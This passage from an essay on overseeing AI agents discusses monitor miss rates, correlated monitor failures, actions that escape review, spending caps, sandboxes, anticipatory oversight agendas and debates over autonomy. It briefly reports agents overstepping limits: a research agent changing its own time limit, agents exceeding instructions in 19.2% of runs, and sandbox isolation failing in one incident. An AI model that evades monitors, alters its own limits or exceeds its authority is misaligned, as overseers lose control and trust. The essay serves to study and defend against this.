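Anthropic's 52 real cases are probably closer to everyday work than staged attacks are, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. In its August article, the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is reasonable, but the company's own trial suggests that few people review carefully for long.

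A monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Both companies used their own language models as monitors, and models with similar training may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Two checks that each miss 11% of dangerous actions would together miss only about 1.2% if their misses were unrelated, but still 11% if they missed the same actions. Zhu and Cai similarly warn of correlated failures in systems of several agents. A monitor from another developer might help, though it has probably learned from much of the same public text.

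Other harmful actions never reach the monitor. The bad edit to the shop's date function would go ahead without review because it changes a file inside the project, so the programmer's tests or a later review would have to catch it. In OpenAI's snapshot, the monitor did not review 93% of the agent's actions. It is sensible to exempt actions that cannot affect anything outside the sandbox, but a monitor's catch rate then applies only to the actions it reviews. Trębacz and colleagues write that auto-review does not guarantee security, and that detecting a model that hides its intentions requires other kinds of monitoring.

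Someone also has to check the monitor. OpenAI compares the monitor's decisions with those of users, tracks how often users overrule it, and has people and AI models look for weaknesses. Checking a sample of the actions the monitor allowed would find very few mistakes, because in the illustration reviewers would have to read about 90,000 of them, on average, to find a dangerous one. Planting dangerous actions as tests is far more efficient, but it only shows how the monitor handles the dangers somebody thought to plant. Reports of real harm can reveal others if the company traces each report back to the monitor's decision.

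### Limits that do not depend on detection

A limit set in advance works even if no person or monitor notices a problem. The programmer could give her agent a single operation that corrects the amount on one invoice, instead of access to the whole billing database. The agent cannot delete a customer through that operation, whatever it concludes about the task. Zhu and Cai consider structured operations like this the easiest for people to inspect, because the service can verify who is asking, reject an invalid amount and record the request.

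Isolation limits what an agent can reach. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* points out that agents are easier to isolate than employees. An employee does many jobs and needs access for all of them, while a company can start a new copy of an agent for each task, in a sandbox containing only what that task requires. If the result is bad, the company can delete the copy and start again. Anthropic is less optimistic about maintaining this isolation, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and a task that needs the internet breaks the isolation.

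Caps limit how much damage an agent can do before anyone reacts. With a cap of 10 invoices an hour, the shop's three hours of wrong invoices would have cost at most £150 instead of £600. The cap has to cover all the shop's agents together, or five agents could send 50 an hour. It also has to be set somewhere the agent cannot change it. Passi and Singh describe tests of a research agent from the company Sakana AI in which the agent could change its time limit, and the limit did not hold reliably.

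Companies can also make operations reversible in advance. The shop's "delete" command, for example, could move records to an archive that the agent has no permission to empty.

Caps require less foresight than rules against particular mistakes. The programmer needs to know that sending too many invoices would be harmful, but not why an agent might do it. She still has to know what to count, though, and some harms have no obvious quantity to limit, such as an agent gradually revealing confidential plans across many emails.

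Tight limits also get in the way of legitimate work. If the shop has to send 500 invoices at the end of the month, a cap of 10 an hour makes the job take 50 hours. Someone will raise the cap, and may well forget to lower it again. The shop could avoid this by setting a higher cap in advance for the last day of the month.

### Anticipatory oversight

Permissions and caps don't specify what an agent should do within them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the person responsible should decide much of this before the agent starts. She loses the benefit of delegating if she reviews every action, but she finds the harm too late if she reviews only overall patterns afterwards.

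One example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her email. Each time the agent declines a meeting, the refusal is easy to justify, because the time was taken or the topic seemed minor. Over a week, though, it mostly turns away her students, who tend to ask at short notice. She cares a lot about supervising students, but she never wrote that down, and no single refusal would have revealed the problem.

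Baum and colleagues want her to write a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes and the limits of its authority. It would also list what to consider when no rule settles a case, and when the agent must hand a decision back to her. She would then inspect the agent's work regularly and revise the agenda. After the bad week, she might add that the agent has to ask before it declines a student. She would still intervene during the work, but mostly at points she had chosen in advance.

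One objection to setting limits in advance is that nobody can foresee every case. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites scholars who argue that greater autonomy makes it both more important and harder to anticipate harms. Baum and colleagues accept that a complete agenda is impossible, because a new fact can always overturn a sensible rule. For example, a rule that lets the agent decline unsolicited requests from journalists may no longer be sensible when a request comes from an old collaborator who now writes for a newspaper. They therefore treat the agenda as a draft that improves with each inspection.

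Revision works well for mistakes that the group leader can repair. She can apologise to a student for a scheduling mistake and offer another time, but a better agenda will not retrieve an unpublished manuscript that the agent has forwarded to the wrong person. She would do better to block the agent from forwarding attachments at all, and to use trial and error only for meetings.

An agenda can also become outdated while the agent is still working. In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) reports that the computer engineer Daniel Alabi thinks OpenAI relied too heavily on an assessment made at the start of its July test. New risks can arise during a long task, so Alabi wants a fresh assessment whenever an agent gains a capability. The group leader could make this one of her conditions for handing back a decision, but something other than the agent would have to detect the new capability.

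If the agenda is only text that the model reads, it is an instruction, and the agents Zhang and colleagues tested exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of runs. Baum and colleagues recognise that an agenda needs technical mechanisms to make it binding. They say the company should postpone a high-risk use if these mechanisms are not good enough for it. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not tested whether people prevent more harm when they write such agendas.

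Inspection also takes time. If the agent handles 30 messages an hour for a 40-hour week, reading its 1,200 decisions at 15 seconds each takes five hours. With a table of refusals grouped by type of sender, she could see the problem with students in a minute, but she would have to think of grouping them that way. Baum and colleagues also warn that written agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control, in which case this oversight would also be nominal.

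They hold that the group leader must answer for harm within her role even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. They mean that she owes an explanation, and may deserve no blame once she has given it. If the system failed to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider owes an explanation too. This seems fairer than putting all the blame on the overseer, provided people outside the company can get an answer from both.

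### Whether the fragility is inherent

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control passes from people to the model. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then how to use tools, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it creates and runs new code. The paper argues that the risks grow along this scale because mistakes build on one another and people give up more control. It prefers semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, to fully autonomous ones.

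Mitchell and colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face, based this on a review of the benefits and risks that research papers, product descriptions and news reports attribute to agents. The review is a useful catalogue, but it does not measure how quickly harm increases with autonomy. Their conclusion also depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. Coding agents create and run new code every day, which puts them at the top of the scale. But Mitchell and colleagues argue against systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent in a well-built sandbox has such constraints. On that reading, they are mostly arguing for keeping enforced limits.

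Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) set a different limit in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, rejecting systems that can develop their own objectives and lack responsible human oversight. A company could accept both papers' limits and still sell a coding agent that works overnight in a sandbox.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are much more confident that people can stay in control by familiar means. They list auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs), narrow permissions and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). They don't assume that agents are reliable. A later paper they co-authored proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The distinction matters to overseers because a company can give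 people the tenth of tasks that an agent always fails, but has to check everything if the agent fails a different tenth each time.

Understanding AI makes a practical case for the same view. Its writer found Claude Code's permission prompts hard to understand and soon gave blanket approval to many commands. He still thinks control is manageable, because organisations already handle important decisions by writing a proposal, reviewing it and only then carrying it out. An agent might design a factory in five minutes, but building it takes months, so a week of review adds little delay. This argument is convincing for factories but less so for a billing agent, which may carry out its plan in seconds.

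A reader replied that these methods fail against highly capable systems, because a sandbox works only if the agent cannot escape it, and approval works only if the agent cannot talk people into giving it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, objects more broadly that AI might change human life more than any earlier technology, in which case experience with earlier ones would be a poor guide.

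Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI intended its agents to work in isolation, and the isolation failed, which fits the reader's argument. But OpenAI had also left its monitors off, dismissed a warning and restarted the evaluations too soon. Better management could have prevented all three mistakes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often agents cause serious harm at companies where the ordinary controls are switched on and tested, and whether that rate rises as agents become more capable. No company has published such figures.

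Some weaknesses seem inherent. People miss rare dangers, and no overseer can tell apart two situations that look identical in every available record. Passi and Singh argue that failure is normal for agents, and that better agents will fail less often but also make their users complacent. However, one weak safeguard does not make the whole arrangement fail. A company that expects its reviewer to miss most dangerous commands can still cap what its agents spend and keep backups that the agents cannot reach.

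The main argument for moving human judgement from single actions to plans and boundaries is that one careful decision can cover many actions. A person can take an hour to choose a spending cap, which then applies to every purchase. That care is needed because a mistake in the cap also applies to every purchase. There is still little evidence that people judge plans well, though, because nobody has tested how often they notice a dangerous step in one.

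Zhu and Cai propose a rule, justified delegation, under which a company should let an agent do more only where it has evidence that the agent's authority is limited, that failures will be detected, and that people can recover from them and keep suitable control. Under this rule, the programmer might let her agent draft invoices for a month while she checks them all. If the drafts are good, and she has tested that she can cancel an invoice before the customer receives it, she could let the agent send invoices under £100. Mitchell and colleagues would presumably doubt that any evidence could justify full autonomy, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect each industry to gather such evidence with experience.
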